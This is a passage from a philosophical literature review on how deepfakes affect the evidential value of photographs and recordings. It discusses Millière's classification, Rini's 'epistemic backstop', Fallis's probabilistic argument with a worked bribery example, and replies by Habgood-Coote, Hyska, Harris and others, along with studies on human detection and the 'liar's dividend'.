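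The two approaches can classify the same picture differently. Crippen observes that people now use the word "photograph" for images that are "transparent enough", such as portraits with filtered faces or holiday scenes with improved backgrounds. If usage determines what counts as a photograph, a zoomed picture with invented brickwork is one for as long as people treat it that way. By Millière's test, the picture is no longer purely archival, even if nobody has noticed that the brickwork is invented.

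## What deepfakes do to recordings as evidence, and where the paper stands

Most people care more about whether they can rely on a zoomed picture than about whether it still counts as a photograph. Rini and Fallis argue that deepfakes make even genuine recordings less useful as evidence. Millière cites their work but sets it aside. Later writers often discuss Rini, Fallis and Millière together.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

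People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that testimony works partly because people who pass on falsehoods risk their reputations, and that recordings, which she calls an "epistemic backstop", increase that risk.

Some recordings correct false statements that people have already made. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he turned over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public didn't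 believe him, and he soon had to resign.

Rini thinks recordings matter more for deterring false testimony than for correcting it. People who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to be careful in what they say about it. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, and a month later he admitted he had none. Comey would have known that tapes might exist, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth, and Trump's empty threat made Comey more believable. Rini accepts that this may apply only to public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home.

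Rini's main fear is that people will learn to distrust all recordings. She worries less that they will believe fakes. If viewers have to ask whether the person who posted a video is honest, they are relying on someone's word again, and the video is no longer an independent check. Fukuda's excuse would have been stronger if he could have said that anyone with a laptop could clone his voice. Rini's claim that recordings deter false testimony is harder to assess, because she only suspects that people give less of it than they did before recording became common.

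### How fakes weaken genuine videos

Fallis's argument, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), is about probability. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set out the measure he borrows from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R, such as a video, carries the information that an event S happened if and only if

P(R | S) > P(R | not-S).

A video carries information that an event happened only if the video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the more information the video carries. Deepfakes raise the second probability, so viewers who can't tell real videos from fakes get less information from both.

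Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose 1% of politicians have taken a bribe, genuine videos of the bribe appear for half of them, and fake bribery videos appear for 0.1% of the innocent politicians. Out of 100,000 politicians, 1,000 took a bribe, 500 of them appear in genuine videos, and 99 innocent politicians appear in fakes. A viewer who sees one of these 599 videos and knows nothing else should be about 83% confident that the bribe happened.

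If the chance of a fake rises to 5%, there are still 500 genuine videos but now 4,950 fakes, so the viewer's confidence should fall to about 9%. The video is still evidence, since it raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 9%. But it is now only ten times more likely to exist if the politician was guilty than if the politician was innocent, down from 500 times.

A recording can also carry information about one thing but not another. Documentary makers cloned Anthony Bourdain's voice to read an email he had written, then placed the clip among real archival recordings without telling viewers. Viewers who took the clip as evidence of his words weren't misled, but they would naturally also have assumed that he had been recorded reading the email and that the tone and pauses were his. Anyone who checked the clip against the email would have found that the words matched and might have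 trusted the recording even more.

### Norms, costs and sources

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) denies that viewers ever relied on the camera alone. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments, which holds that someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers. Someone who learns from a video likewise depends on a community that follows rules for making, editing and presenting videos. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, but so did many earlier fakes. He therefore expects deepfakes to make video somewhat less reliable without turning it into a different sort of source.

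People faked photographs long before deepfakes. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors, replaced their heads with those of communards, and sold the results as dated pictures of atrocities. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. Newspaper photographs later became more trustworthy. Habgood-Coote credits journalists, who built a professional identity around reporting facts and turned "faker" into an insult.

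This history is good evidence that trust in photographs can survive a lot of faking. But the change took decades, and it happened in newsrooms, where editors decided what to print. It's less clear how the same pressure would work on someone who posts a video anonymously.

In *The politics of past and future*, Hyska defends Rini against Habgood-Coote. She agrees that norms matter, but points out that if everyone had abandoned them in 2005, video would still have been much harder to fake than photographs. This difficulty helped to support the norms. A rule against faking deters people only if they might get caught, and a video of the same scene could expose a doctored photograph. If video becomes easy to fake, the system that keeps recordings reliable gets weaker, even if the norms stay the same. Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes do some damage, and Hyska accepts that new norms or tools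 might repair it, so their views are closer than they first appear.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept Fallis's point about information but doubt that the threat is serious. They compare deepfakes to harmless milk snakes, some of which have the same stripes as venomous coral snakes. If the mimics became too common, predators would ignore the stripes and the mimicry would stop working. Deepfakes likewise depend on people trusting video. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also describe several things that limit fakes: most people who share and look at pictures want them to be accurate, automatic cameras leave little room for interference, convincing fakes cost more to make than honest photographs, and professions such as photojournalism punish cheats.

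Two of these safeguards are weaker than they were in 2022. A convincing deepfake then required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and a lot of footage of both people. Deepfakes have become easier to make since, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga allowed that photographs could lose their standing if fakes became as easy to make as genuine ones. Automatic cameras are also less of a guarantee now that some phones add invented detail automatically. Millière's work on phone photographs is relevant to the debate about evidence on this point.

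Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that trusting videos could still be worthwhile even if most were fake, provided that being fooled did little harm. If most of the fakes showed cats doing funny things, for example, believing them would do little harm. The argument is weaker for serious accusations. At 9% confidence, acting on the bribery video makes sense only if ignoring a real bribe is at least about ten times as bad as punishing an innocent politician. Even when acting on a video is the best policy, the video may be too weak to justify believing that the event happened.

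Fakes also might not stop once people became wary. Cavedon-Taylor compares them to internet trolling, which became normal and more sophisticated, although someone might have expected it to fade because it relies on other people being sincere.

Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a video's value as evidence depends mostly on who presents it. He expands on this in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, arguing that a clip from a reputable news organisation is strong evidence, while the same clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence, however realistic it looks. People could always mislead viewers by changing a video's speed, using lookalikes or lying about the context, so in his view the footage alone was never enough to show what happened.

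In the bribery example, a good source can do much to restore the viewer's confidence. Suppose a broadcaster shows every genuine bribery video but only one in fifty fakes. The chance that it shows a fake of a given innocent politician is then 5% divided by 50, or 0.1%, and the viewer's confidence goes back up to 83%.

This depends on the broadcaster being able to spot fakes, and on viewers trusting the right broadcasters. Harris admits that viewers often don't, citing people who decided that the Moon landing footage was fabricated. Habgood-Coote notes that Rini could also reply that Harris has conceded her main point. If a video is only as trustworthy as the source that vouches for it, it can't provide an independent check on that source.

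### How viewers and voters have responded

People can't make up for weak sources by looking harder. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people who played an online quiz. The players correctly identified images as real or generated 62% of the time, and did better with portraits than with landscapes. They had chosen to play and knew some images were generated, so people scrolling through a feed probably do worse.

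If viewers were equally accurate with real and fake bribery videos, judging that the video looked real would raise their confidence only from 9% to about 14%, whereas the broadcaster raised it to 83%.

Cloned voices are also hard to detect. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. So it is unsurprising that critics missed the Bourdain clone, especially since they had no reason to suspect one.

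The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss true recordings as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested something close to this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed when there was video.

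That result counts against the idea that Rini's backstop had already disappeared, and it fits what happened to Fukuda. But Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before text-to-video models could produce convincing footage, so the same denials might work better now. People can also doubt a video without any politician encouraging them to, and their doubts can have serious consequences. In *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization*, Hyska recounts that people in Gabon suspected a 2018 video of the country's leader, Ali Bongo, was a deepfake meant to hide his death, and that an attempted coup followed.

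Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that deepfakes should have disrupted elections by now if they were going to. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used fake images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's medical adviser during the pandemic. DeSantis still dropped out, and Trump won the 2024 election. A study of similar attempts in ten other countries in 2023 also found little effect.

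We can't tell from a campaign's loss what effect one advertisement had. Rini's main worry also wouldn't necessarily show up in election results, because voters could stop believing recordings and still choose the same candidate as before.

Cavedon-Taylor also asks why people don't make more political deepfakes. He suggests that politics in many democracies is already so dishonest that fakes make little difference. If so, he argues, making politics more truthful could give deepfakes more power to disrupt it.

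### What later writers take from Millière

Hyska makes the most substantial use of Millière's classification. She starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between showing and telling. Someone who tells you something expects you to believe it partly because you recognise that they want you to and you trust them, while someone who shows you something relies on independent evidence. In Grice's example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, and she doesn't need to trust him to conclude that John is dead.

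Hyska quotes Millière to explain why a drawing usually can't be evidence of this sort. The person who made it could have drawn anything, so its creation was "directly mediated by the producer's desires and beliefs", which Millière had said is not true of recordings. Hyska also uses his category of totally synthetic media. People have altered existing photographs since the nineteenth century, but now someone with very little skill can generate a convincing image without starting from a particular photograph.

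Hyska concludes that people who present photographs and videos are now telling their audience something, where they used to be showing it. The audience accepts that something is a video because they trust the presenter, and may not accept it if they distrust her. The video is therefore no longer evidence independent of the presenter's honesty. Hyska thinks this matters in politics even when the audience would have believed the speaker anyway, because showing people the evidence lets them judge it for themselves and expresses respect for them as equals.

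Hyska's argument is in some tension with Millière's. He denies that a deepfake maker's beliefs shape Tom Cruise's face the way a painter's beliefs would shape a portrait, while she compares generated images to pen drawings. Both can be right, because the training data may determine what the face looks like while the maker decides what Cruise appears to do. Hyska's argument depends only on the second point. She also treats "totally synthetic" as a fairly clear category, whereas Millière went on to argue that generated images don't fit neatly into it. Her argument holds either way, since a face swap can also make an audience doubt a genuine video.

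In her paper on public announcements, Hyska cites Millière only in a footnote on partially synthetic media. Her topic is common knowledge, which requires people to know something, know that the others know it, and so on. She imagines a town where every resident secretly saw the mayor steal public money, but each believes that nobody else did. If a distrusted neighbour plays a video of the theft at a town meeting, everyone learns that everyone knows. But if the mayor has been circulating deepfakes, each resident still knows the video is genuine but can't tell whether the others believe it, which makes it harder for them to act together.

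Other writers use the paper mainly as a guide to terms. In *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes*, a December 2025 post on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Tobias Flattery refers readers to Millière for "a detailed taxonomy and terminology", but he says he will use "deepfake" loosely himself, and he does. Such a guide is useful, since Habgood-Coote's definition counts even a photograph taken with deep-learning autofocus as a deepfake. But writers can borrow the paper's terms, or compare classifications as Pierini does, without accepting Millière's view that the old categories have broken down.

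Cavedon-Taylor observes that several replies to Rini and Fallis rely on deepfakes being broadly continuous with older media, and he presents Millière as challenging this assumption. He lists Millière among those who think deepfakes are relatively unique, and Habgood-Coote and Atencia-Linares and Artiga among those who don't. He warns, though, that not everyone in the first group shares Rini's and Fallis's pessimism.

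The two sides of this list disagree less than they seem to, because Habgood-Coote mostly discusses the history of deception and the norms that restrained it, while Millière discusses how machines make images. Millière's thesis therefore doesn't by itself support pessimism about evidence, nor does continuity with older media by itself support optimism. In the bribery example, the viewer's confidence falls to 9% whether the 4,950 false videos come from a generative model or from actors who look like the politicians.
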